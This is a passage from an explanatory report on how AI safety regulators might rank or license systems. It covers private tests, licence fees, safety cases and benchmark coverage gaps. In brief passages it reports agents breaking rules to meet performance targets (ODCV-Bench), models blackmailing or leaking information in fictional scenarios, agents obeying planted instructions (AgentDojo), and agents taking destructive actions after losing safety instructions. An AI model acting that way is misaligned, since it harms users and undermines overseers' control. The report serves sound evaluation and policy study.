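| Cost of preparing for each hazard | Regulator announces the hazard | Regulator keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
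| 5 | Developer prepares for that one | Developer prepares for all ten |
| 15 | Developer prepares for that one | Developer prepares for none |

Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard do better when the school announces exactly what the exam requires, while more able students learn more under a vaguer standard. By analogy, a large developer with its own safety team might prepare well for a hidden test, while a small one might give up. The regulator could also raise the penalty. In the example, a penalty above 150 makes the developer prepare for all ten hazards, even if preparing for each one costs 15.

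In Truong and colleagues' game, secrecy never makes things worse in this way, because the developer has a fixed capacity and only decides how to divide it. A real developer can also decide to spend less on safety altogether. A regulator could therefore announce that it will always test the hazards it worries about most and choose the rest at random.

Announcing a hazard doesn't require publishing the questions. With AILuminate, MLCommons publishes the hazard categories and some practice prompts but not the official ones.

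### What secrecy costs

Open tests let outsiders find mistakes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell caught the overstrict ForbiddenQuestions scorer because they had its prompts and could compare it with other scorers. With a private test, that fault might have stayed in the ranking for years. Private tests also prevent developers from checking grades they think are wrong, and the public has to trust that the regulator treated everyone alike. Truong and colleagues themselves say that private benchmarks are harder to audit and reduce public accountability. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), which argues for a sealed exam, accepts that open benchmarks are easier to reproduce and reuse.

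MLCommons had to weigh these drawbacks when it released a benchmark in October 2026 that measures how much less safe systems become under known jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give two reasons for keeping the attack prompts and code private. Attackers could use them, particularly against open models that nobody can patch centrally. Also, the more material is public, the harder it is to show that developers haven't trained on it.

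They also withheld some results, publishing an overall grade for each of the eight systems but only the average across all eight for each hazard. They did this because they were worried about accuracy as well as misuse. The benchmark starts from only 24 prompts per hazard, and the AI models that judge the responses make more errors than MLCommons wants. They expect to publish more detail once they can attach proper margins of error, but for weapons of mass destruction they expect to keep publishing only the average.

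MLCommons treated each publication decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the expected harm. Like other maximin rules, this one undervalues benefits. For example, child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing each system's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Withholding the results for each hazard also prevents buyers from applying their own weights, as they would under the first and third views.

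MLCommons reserves the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, whose scrutiny is meant to replace the public's. Maple and colleagues report that this has so far included a review of the attacks by an MLCommons member organisation. A regulator would need more independent reviewers. It would also have to decide who on its own side may see the prompts, which is awkward when expertise is concentrated in industry. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the benchmark.

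### Private tests in a simulated market

A private test can also drift from its public description. Dave and colleagues studied this in a simulated market with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator, and fixed rules governed the rest. (Three of the four authors also worked on the game with hidden tasks.) Most of the simulation's 13 benchmarks tested capability. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a system's score and how well the system served the customers whose needs were closest to what the benchmark tested.

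When all the benchmarks in the simulation went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten of them. It widened on the other three, which were instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, in every one of ten runs. In the simulation, a private test weights the underlying skills slightly differently from its public version. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although customers were no better served.

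This is weak evidence about real markets because Dave and colleagues chose the skills and weights themselves and offer the results only as hypotheses. It is also weak evidence for the fourth view's main claim. In a version where fixed rules made all the decisions, 93 to 96% of the change came from scoring the same systems with different weights, and hardly any came from developers investing differently. When private tests used the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

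A regulator can guard against this kind of drift by checking that its private test gives each hazard the weight stated in its public description. It could run the public and private versions on a few systems whose developers haven't prepared for either, and investigate any hazard on which the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

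## Fifth view: license systems against a standard instead of ranking them

A ranking always puts one system first and another last, even if all of them are dangerous or all of them are very safe. People who hold the fifth view think the regulator should instead assess each system separately and license it if it is safe enough.

Suppose the regulator sets a maximum failure rate of 6% on each of the three tested hazards. B gets a licence because it fails 5% of the time on each. A doesn't, because it fails 10% of the time on hazard 3, even though its average is lower than B's. C gets no licence until its developer reports the missing result, so the regulator no longer has to decide how to treat the gap, as it did when ranking the systems.

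Under licensing, the regulator still has to decide how much each hazard matters. Setting the same 6% limit for abusive language and nerve agents would make as little sense as weighting them equally in a ranking. The regulator also has to decide how safe is safe enough, which ranking doesn't require. A public body that needs one system still has to choose among the licensed ones.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

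The developer knows more about its system than the regulator does and can produce evidence more cheaply, so supporters of licensing want the developer to prove that the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the makers of the most capable systems do this by writing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It consists of an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the arguments hold). Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the safety case convinces them otherwise.

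In one illustration, the objective is for the system to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the system isn't capable of causing such an event, citing test results, expert opinion and reports from outsiders who tried to make it misbehave.

Regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways already require an approved safety case before they grant some licences. Such industries used to rely on fixed design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following the rules made a plant safe. For AI, nobody even knows which rules would be enough. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods, but the regulator then needs the expertise to judge them, and two reviewers may disagree. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge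 that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

### An entry fee and a menu of licences

A developer that privately doubts its system is safe could still write a persuasive safety case for it. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh and colleagues look for a licensing scheme that such a developer would rather stay out of.

The developer pays a fee C to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence fixes in advance how much the developer can earn after each possible test result, up to a maximum of R. (Strictly, it sets the highest price at which the developer may sell.) Let P be the system's evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each test result z, and let π(z) be what licence π pays after that result. The regulator wants a menu that satisfies two conditions:

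E_P[π(z)] ≤ C for every licence π, if P is non-compliant;

E_P[π(z)] > C for at least one licence π, if P is compliant.

A developer then expects to profit from entering if its system meets the standard, and has nothing to gain otherwise. Singh and colleagues call this the perfect market outcome.

In the simplest licensing scheme, a developer pays a fee C to enter a system in an ordinary hypothesis test and receives a licence worth R if it passes. The null hypothesis is that the system is non-compliant, and the fee keeps such systems out if their chance of passing by luck is at most C/R. Suppose the standard is a failure rate below 5%, and the regulator passes any system that fails at most once in 100 independent trials. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes about 3.7% of the time, so if a licence is worth $100 million, the fee should be about $3.7 million.

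| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Expected profit after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.2% | −$3.5 million |
| 5% | 3.7% | zero |
| 2% | 40% | $36.6 million |
| 1% | 74% | $69.9 million |

The fee also makes it expensive to submit many variants in the hope that one passes by luck. Submitting the 27 variants from the earlier example would cost about $100 million, for the same 64% chance that at least one passes.

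The word "perfect" describes only who enters. A system with a true failure rate of 2% easily meets the standard but fails this test 60% of the time, and a small company might not be able to risk $3.7 million on those odds. The regulator can help by adding a longer test to the menu, for example 1,000 trials with at most 37 failures. A system with a failure rate of 5% passes that test about 3% of the time, so the same fee still deters its developer. A system with a failure rate of 4% passes about 35% of the time, compared with 9% on the short test.

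### Betting scores

A licence can also gain or lose value after every trial, as if the developer were betting on its own system. For a 5% standard, the licence starts with a value of C, and after each trial the regulator multiplies its value by

1 + λ(0.05 − f),

where f is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The licence's final value can't exceed R. The developer chooses λ, the size of its bet. When λ is 0.5, the licence gains 2.5% with each safe response and loses 47.5% with each failure.

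If the true rate is exactly 5%, these gains and losses balance on average, so the developer can't expect to earn more than its fee. If the rate is higher, the licence tends to lose value. With the example's $3.7 million fee, a system that fails twice in 100 trials has a licence worth about $11.5 million, and one that fails eight times has a licence worth about $0.2 million. A system with a true rate of 2% would typically reach the $100 million maximum after about 290 trials.

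This suits a regulator that collects evidence over time. The developer can change its bet as results come in, as long as it sets each bet before the trial. But the method requires a standard based on an average, such as a failure rate.

### Which standards can the regulator enforce?

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu satisfying both conditions exists exactly when the non-compliant evidence distributions form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set. In this example, "closed" means that a system exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. "Convex" means that a random mixture of any two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

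Half of the proof follows from the fact that a mixture's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs of the systems in it. If two systems each have an expected payoff of at most C from every licence, so does any mixture of them. A menu that excludes both systems therefore also excludes the mixture, and if the mixture is compliant, the menu excludes a developer it should admit.

For the other half, suppose the set is closed and convex. By a standard theorem in geometry, every compliant distribution then has a scoring function whose expected value is higher under that distribution than under any non-compliant one. The regulator rescales this function so that a non-compliant developer's expected payoff is at most C and every payoff is between zero and R. The menu contains one such licence for each compliant distribution.

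A single limit on a failure rate meets the condition, because if two systems each fail at least 5% of the time, a mixture of them does too. A list of separate limits usually doesn't meet the condition.

### Two bad systems that pass together

Suppose the standard requires a failure rate below 5% on each of two hazards. System F fails 8% of the time on the first hazard and never on the second. System G has the reverse rates, so neither system qualifies for a licence. But if the developer sends each request to F or G at random with equal probability, the combined service fails 4% of the time on each hazard and meets both limits.

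Singh and colleagues treat this as a way round the rules, since the developer hasn't improved either model. Whether the regulator should mind depends on what the limits are for. If they are meant to keep harmful responses rare, the combined service does as well as a single model with failure rates of 4% and 4%. The developer could do better by sending all requests about the first hazard to G and all those about the second to F. Both failure rates would then be zero, and few people would consider that a way round the rules.

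Switching models once a day looks more like evasion. An attacker who works out which model is running can wait for the weaker one, raising the chance of success in ten attempts from 34% to 57%. The developer might also stop using one of the models after getting the licence. A regulator could reasonably license the combined service on condition that the developer keeps choosing a model at random for every request.

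Singh and colleagues' conservative remedy is to ban every mixture of non-compliant systems, which makes the banned set convex. In this example, a system with rates of 5% and 0% is non-compliant, as is one with rates of 0% and 5%, so the regulator also has to ban every mixture of the two. A single limit then replaces the two separate ones, and a system qualifies only if its rates add up to less than 5%.

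This keeps out the combined service, but it also keeps out an ordinary model that fails 3% of the time on each hazard. The more hazards there are, the lower the average failure rate has to be. With 5% limits on AILuminate's twelve categories, the twelve rates would have to add up to less than 5%, an average of about 0.4% each. With the 6% limits from the start of this section, B would lose its licence because its three rates add up to 15%.

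The regulator could replace the list with one limit on a weighted average. This is the first view's single score with a pass mark, so a good result on one hazard could again make up for a bad one on another.

With enough independent trials, a regulator can often keep its separate limits. The proof treats the whole test record as one piece of evidence, so a "mixture" means choosing F or G once and using it for the entire test. The combined service chooses again for every request, which produces a different record. Suppose the regulator runs 1,000 trials on each hazard and allows at most 37 failures on each. F and G almost never pass, and no system that breaks either limit passes more than about 3% of the time. The combined service passes about 12% of the time, and the model with a 3% failure rate on each hazard passes about 83% of the time. A fee of 3.7% of the licence's value therefore keeps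 out every non-compliant system while letting in both of these. Compliant systems very close to the limits need more trials before entering is worth the fee.

### Three experiments

Singh and colleagues' first experiment uses an artificial case with three possible outcomes. The regulator bans three distributions, each of which gives two outcomes a 35% chance and the third a 30% chance. The developer picks one of these distributions at random each time, so every outcome comes up a third of the time. The developer gets a licence if the regulator compares the evidence with each banned distribution separately, but not if the regulator also compares it with all their mixtures. This shows the loophole only if the regulator wanted to ban the mixture.

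The second experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of images for testing whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a model can do well by looking at the background. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and another with a method that focuses on the groups of images where the model does worst. With a fee of 15 and a maximum payoff of 250, the second model's licence reached the maximum after the regulator had used 300 samples to set up the test. The ordinary model never earned back its fee. Most of the difference came from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator's task was easy, because it had defined non-compliance as any mixture of the ordinary model and random guessing.

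In the third, the regulator required the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to be below 60 percentage points. It had no list of banned distributions and used a betting score based on how often paired predictions for the two groups differed. This score overstates the gap, so a developer with a true gap of 50 points might stay out despite meeting the standard. Developers took part only when their gap was about 45 points or less. If the paired predictions are independent, the score in effect lowers the limit from 60 points to 52.5.

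The experiments show that the licences can work as designed, but no experiment involves a safety test for language models or a real company. The theory also assumes that developers maximise expected profit and don't coordinate. Singh and colleagues warn that cautious companies may behave differently and that the cost of entry could strengthen the largest companies.

### Trying a system on a few people first

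Some harms appear only when people use a system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a regulator that is unsure how much a system will harm people other than its users, and a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator.

They propose a decision in two stages. The regulator first either approves a full release or limits the system to a certain number of users. After seeing what happens, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. In their model, the regulator should approve a full release straight away if

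e ≤ (u − i)/(N + 1),

where u is what the system is worth to a user, i is the expected harm to that user, e is the expected harm that each use does to each person affected, and N is the number of people. The extra 1 is there because the developer suffers the harm too.

A limited release can be better than a ban. Suppose a full release would bring benefits of 100 in each period and is equally likely to cause harm of zero or 300. Its expected value is −50, so the regulator shouldn't approve it yet. A trial on 1% of the population would have an expected loss of 0.5. If it would reveal which case is true, the regulator has a 50% chance of being able to approve a release worth 100, so the trial is worth about 49.5 overall. In practice a small trial might reveal nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the chance of learning something rises with the number of users, and they set the limit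 where the expected harm from one more user equals the value of what the regulator might learn from that user.

They also considered taxing developers for the harm they cause. An optimistic developer expects to owe little and so releases too widely. A tax set in advance could correct for this, but the regulator would need to know how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A direct limit on users avoids this problem because the regulator can set it without knowing what the developer believes.

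There are precedents outside AI. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began letting firms try new products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Governments have also allowed trials of self-driving cars in restricted areas.

The model assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. The regulator can order a company to switch off a system that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. For open models, the regulator would have to run the trial before the developer publishes the parameters.

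### When a weak standard makes products less safe

Often one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. The regulator has to decide which of them must meet the standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard on the second company alone can make the final product less safe.

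In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number, and the product's revenue rises with it. The first company raises safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of b₀². The second raises it further to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². The product then earns b₁. If the two companies split this equally, the results are:

| Minimum safety required | First company's contribution | Final safety | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
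|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the second company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the first company and 1 from the second | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, each company contributes 0.25 to the product's safety. Once the second company has to reach 0.49, the first can spend nothing on safety and rely on the second. The second still makes a tiny profit, so it doesn't drop out. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the second company makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 lowers its safety by almost a quarter.

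A standard of 0.5 or more can't have this effect, because any product on sale has to meet it. Standards for both companies can work even better, since each can then count on the other to comply. In the table's last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that unless one company takes all the revenue, some weak standard will backfire. They found the same pattern in simulations where companies also invested in performance. The model assumes that one company's safety work can fully replace the other's. But a hospital software company may be unable to remove a dangerous ability that the original developer left in, which would give the regulator an even stronger reason to set a standard for the original developer.

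### Rewarding developers who exceed the standard

Critics object that a developer who meets the standard has no reason to go further. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a model where safety costs money and the regulator measures it without error, every developer that enters spends exactly enough to reach the threshold.

Real tests have errors, which weakens the objection. In the example with 100 trials and a licence worth $100 million, lowering the failure rate from 2% to 1% raises the chance of passing from 40% to 74%, so the improvement is worth about $33 million to the developer. The incentive to improve fades only when the system is almost certain to pass. A longer test reduces this incentive because a system just inside the limit becomes more likely to pass.

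Bornstein and colleagues want to reward extra safety directly. Their regulator rejects every system below the threshold, pairs the rest at random, and gives a bonus to the developer of the safer system in each pair. The bonus might be a tax credit or a faster review. They call this an auction because developers in effect bid by spending money on safety, which they don't get back if they lose. If p is the cost of reaching the threshold, a developer that values the bonus at v should spend

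p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(z) is the share of entrants that value the bonus at z or less. This is more than p for any developer that values the bonus more than some of its rivals do. In one of their cases, where reaching the threshold costs 0.5 and a developer values the bonus at 0.2, it should spend about 0.555, or 11% more than the minimum.

In simulations with 100,000 developers, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and spending on safety by up to 20%, compared with the threshold alone. The gains were largest when the cost of reaching the threshold was moderate. Some of the gain came from offering more money, because developers in the comparison group had no chance of a bonus.

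Random pairing has another advantage that Bornstein and colleagues don't discuss. A system's chance of winning rises gradually with its rank, so the rewards for neighbouring ranks don't differ enough to start a race to overtake. But the regulator has to decide which system in each pair is safer, which licensing was supposed to avoid. If it licensed A and B and then drew them as a pair, it would again need to know how much hazard 3 matters. It could split the bonus whenever reasonable weightings rank the two systems differently.

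### Hazards outside the licence

A licence based on tests has the same coverage gap as a ranking based on them. If two systems give the same results on hazards 1 to 3, they have the same evidence distribution, and no menu of licences can separate them, even if one is far more dangerous on the untested hazard 4. A menu also can't separate a safe system from one that the developer has trained only to pass the test, so a licensing regulator still needs private tests or some other defence against gaming.

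The gap may do more harm under licensing, because customers could take a licence to mean the government has found the system safe. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen standard could lend "false legitimacy" to weak requirements. The regulator can reduce this risk by stating on the licence which hazards it tested for.

The regulator can also ask for evidence that doesn't come from tests. In a safety case, the developer of A would have to explain why hazard 4 is acceptable even though no test for it exists, and a reviewer could reject a weak explanation. A limited release might reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of, if users and the developer report what goes wrong. The regulator could therefore issue temporary licences and require developers to apply again when someone builds a test for hazard 4.

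## How much do safety tests miss?

The regulator has no test for hazard 4 under any of the five rules. How much this matters depends on how well results on the other three hazards predict results on hazard 4. If they are poor predictors, even a careful ranking could reveal almost nothing about overall safety.

### When a lead is secure

Suppose A's average failure rate on the tested hazards is d percentage points lower than B's. Untested hazards have a share u of the total weight, and the two systems' rates on them can differ by at most R points. In the worst case A is R points worse than B on the untested hazards, so its overall lead is

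(1 − u)d − uR,

which is positive only if

u < d/(d + R).

The table gives the most weight that untested hazards can have before a lead stops being secure.

| Largest difference on untested hazards (R) | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4.8% | 20% |
| 5 points | 17% | 50% |
| 2 points | 33% | 71% |

In the running example, A leads B by one point. If all four hazards matter equally, hazard 4 has 25% of the weight, so A's lead is secure only if R is below three points. If hazard 4 is ten times as severe as each of the others, it has 77% of the weight, and R has to be below 0.3 points.

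The value of 20 for R was an assumption, but differences that large do occur. *ActBench* (2026) scored AI agents on 15 kinds of risky behaviour, from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). Scores for state tampering ranged from 0.039 to 0.932. This range overstates R because the condition concerns the gap between two systems that look similar on the tested hazards. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored below 0.10 on 12 of the 15 behaviours, so a regulator with almost any of those tests would already know that it was unsafe.

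Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, provide such a pair. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unsafe score of 6% and GLM-5.1 had 12%. On ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to hit a performance target, Gemini misbehaved in 45% of runs and GLM in 25%. A regulator with only AgentHarm would put Gemini six points ahead, but that lead survives only if rule-breaking has less than 23% of the weight. (With 50 AgentHarm tasks per model, the six points could also be chance.)

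### What the existing tests cover

81% of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for predefined risks. Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 search for new ways to trigger a known kind of failure. Five take problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and test them as safety problems. Only two can reveal risks that nobody anticipated. Just 72 of the 210 document their blind spots.

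These are counts of benchmarks, not of harms. If familiar risks cause most of the harm, it makes sense for most benchmarks to test for them, and u could be small. The review doesn't estimate u.

Li, Fung and colleagues sorted 40 benchmarks for agents into ten categories of risk. None was mainly about robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request. Categories with many benchmarks also had gaps. Seven benchmarks cover memory, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long conversation. Agents in real use have already taken destructive actions because they lost instructions this way. A regulator who checks only whether an agent was tested on memory could therefore miss a known hazard.

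### An audit of agent tests

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much a test suite leaves out. Its method, SafeAudit, first turns each case in a benchmark into a safety rule, such as an instruction to confirm the recipient before sending money. It then cuts the rules down to a short list that makes the agent behave safely on all the benchmark's cases.

A language model then generates new cases for the same tools. It first lists realistic sequences of tool calls and how each could go wrong, then writes user requests around them. Most cases involve ordinary or ambiguous requests, not attackers. The agent gets the rules one by one. The "uncovered rate" is the share of new cases on which it still behaves unsafely after receiving all the rules.

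They applied this to three benchmarks, with four environments from each and 500 new cases per environment. The uncovered rate averaged about 45% for GPT-4o mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried five stronger models in five environments from one of the benchmarks:

| Environment | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
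| Email | 9.8% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 45.0% |
| Health | 13.4% | 17.6% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 39.8% |
| Travel | 8.0% | 26.8% | 25.6% | 21.2% | 46.4% |
| Social media | 7.6% | 22.8% | 20.4% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Bank | 6.6% | 10.8% | 19.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |

The uncovered rate depends on the model as well as on what the benchmark misses. The benchmark and its rules are the same in every column, yet the rate for email ranges from under 10% to 45%, because some models are better at applying a rule to a case it doesn't quite describe. The rate also isn't the share of ordinary requests that go wrong, because the generator searched for failures. On the other hand, the audit covers only tools and environments already in the benchmark, so it can't find hazards that arise elsewhere.

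For a ranking, the order within each row matters more than the size of the numbers. GPT-5 is the safest of the five in every row and Qwen3-32B is the least safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 ranges from second to fourth. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern for chat models when they swapped prompts and scorers.

As the generator produced more cases, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. The share of unsafe cases can settle while new kinds of failure keep appearing, and another generator might settle at a different level, so the plateau does not show that the audit had found everything.

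### Do results on one hazard predict results on another?

The most encouraging evidence is that chat models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how a benchmark ranked 13 models on each of ten categories of harm with how it ranked them on its other categories. The average rank correlations ran from 0.66 for financial advice to 0.84 for adult content, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

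Two features of the study probably raise these figures. The same scorer marked every category within a benchmark, so a quirk in the scorer would affect all of them alike. Also, the three models altered to stop refusing would do badly on almost any safety test.

Results agreed less reliably across different benchmarks for the same category. The correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.85 for fraud, adult content and physical harm, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A regulator with one privacy test therefore can't be confident about the results of another, let alone about an untested hazard.

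Some of the correlation between hazards may reflect how the evaluators ran the tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a shared score format predicted agreement between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests that use an AI judge tend to agree with each other, as do multiple-choice tests.

Another part reflects general ability. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability, and called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Later work found that higher capability can also go with worse results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, models with higher capability scores did worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail someone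 or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety). A regulator whose tests mostly reward ability could therefore rank systems in the wrong order on these hazards.

The correlations are weaker for agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising when a record of an agent's actions was harmless. Scores on closely related hazards did predict each other. After adjusting for knowledge, AgentHarm's correlation with a separate jailbreak test was 0.72, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

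Li, Fung and colleagues also found little agreement when they ranked 12 models on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 if four rankings are unrelated, was 0.10. One benchmark could do little to rank the models, because ten of them never failed it. But when the researchers tested the models with the same kind of attack in four workspaces, such as banking and travel, the rankings agreed well, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.92.

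In that study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every hidden instruction on the AgentDojo benchmark and none on InjecAgent, which tests the same hazard. Li, Fung and colleagues explain that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. That wouldn't explain the clean results on InjecAgent, and scoring reversed by mistake would produce the same pattern.

All these studies use few models, and small samples can mislead badly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* first found a correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks on seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 on 18 models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how reliably a combined score from four safety benchmarks separates models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, but with only six models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined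 score could be useless or very good.

### How strong a correlation would be enough?

A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it leaves a lot of room for reversals. Suppose that, across many systems, the average rate on tested hazards and the rate on untested ones each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that both follow a normal distribution. If A leads B by d points on the tested hazards and the correlation is ρ, A's lead on the untested hazards has a mean of ρd and a standard deviation of

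5 × √(2(1 − ρ²)).

For a one-point lead, with 25% of the weight on untested hazards, this gives:

| Correlation | Untested gap in B's favour exceeded one time in 40 | Chance that A is safer overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 13.3 points | 68% |
| 0.80 | 7.5 points | 81% |
| 0.95 | 3.4 points | 96% |
| 0.98 | 1.8 points | over 99% |

If the regulator uses the middle column as its R, it needs a correlation of about 0.96 to call A's lead secure. The correlations between different hazards described above are all far lower. A regulator that only has to pick one system should still pick A, because A is more likely than not to be safer even at a correlation of 0.22.

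Large leads are much more reliable. With a lead of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8, A would probably be about 8 points ahead on the untested hazards too, and the figure in the middle column would be only 0.3 points. So the disagreement about coverage mostly concerns systems with similar scores. For agents, where correlations are often near zero, it extends to larger leads.

### Severe dangers may be the easiest to miss

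The calculation treats the untested hazards as an ordinary sample, but evaluators may have fewer tests for the worst ones. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens then. They place dangers on a scale of severity from 0 to 10, and each level x has a detection rate r(x). An evaluator reports the most severe danger that any test finds. If a system has really reached level y, the chance of finding nothing at or above a threshold y* is

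exp(−∫ r(x) dx), with the integral running from y* to y.

The evaluator can thus catch a dangerous system at any level between the threshold and the system's true level, and is likely to miss it only if testing is thin across that whole range. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with testing that has a quarter of the detection rate. For a system that has reached level 10, the chances of missing the threshold are roughly:

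| Situation | Strong testing | Weaker testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate at every level, threshold at 5 | close to 0 | just under 10% |
| Detection rate drops sharply above 6, threshold at 5 | 10% | 40% |
| Detection rate drops sharply above 6, threshold set above that point | over 80% | over 80% |

In the last row, strong testing of milder dangers doesn't help. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that all dangers fit on one scale and that tests never raise false alarms. Using it also requires knowing the severity at which testing becomes sparse, which few benchmarks would reveal. According to Yu and colleagues, only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction.

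This makes the coverage condition harder to meet. Severe hazards get more weight, so if the untested hazards are severe, u is large even when there are few of them.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a system passes all n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

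After 100 trials without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below about 3%. After 12,000 such trials, the length of AILuminate's official test, the upper limit falls to 0.025%, which still allows 250 failures in a million similar requests. The ten models that never failed InjecAgent had 50 trials each, so each could have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million requests, the regulator would need three million trials without a failure.

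A hundred rewordings of one prompt support a much weaker claim than a hundred independent trials would. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover hazard 4.

A test result may not even carry over to the same hazard in a different product. Gringras ran the same questions on models directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that split a task into steps or share it among several copies of a model. One scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This was partly because the scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question on, and switching between multiple-choice and open questions can by itself move scores by 5 to 20 points. Even so, a regulator comparing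 the two systems would see their relative scores shift by 35.6 points without any change to the models.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the number of queries expected in use. This could help predict failures too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. But the method relies on test queries resembling future ones, so it can't estimate the risk from hazards those queries don't cover.

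### Estimating failures that nobody has found

It may seem impossible to measure what nobody has seen, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to do part of it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Suppose a regulator collects n random reports of failures and sorts them into types. If s types appear exactly once, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about

s/n.

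If 12 types of failure appear only once in 200 reports, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type is 12/200, or 6%. If 1% of all requests lead to a failure, about 0.06% of requests will lead to a failure of a new type. The estimate works because when many types have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate for deciding when to release software. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In simulations with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, it averaged 8.1%, against a true figure of 7.7%. But it reached or exceeded the true figure in only 57% of runs, so a regulator shouldn't treat a single estimate as an upper bound.

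Theory also guarantees little for small samples. The estimate from 200 independent reports will be within 36 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, according to a formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). With 10,000 reports, the margin falls to about five points. The error is usually smaller than these margins, but the guarantee is too loose to support a licence.

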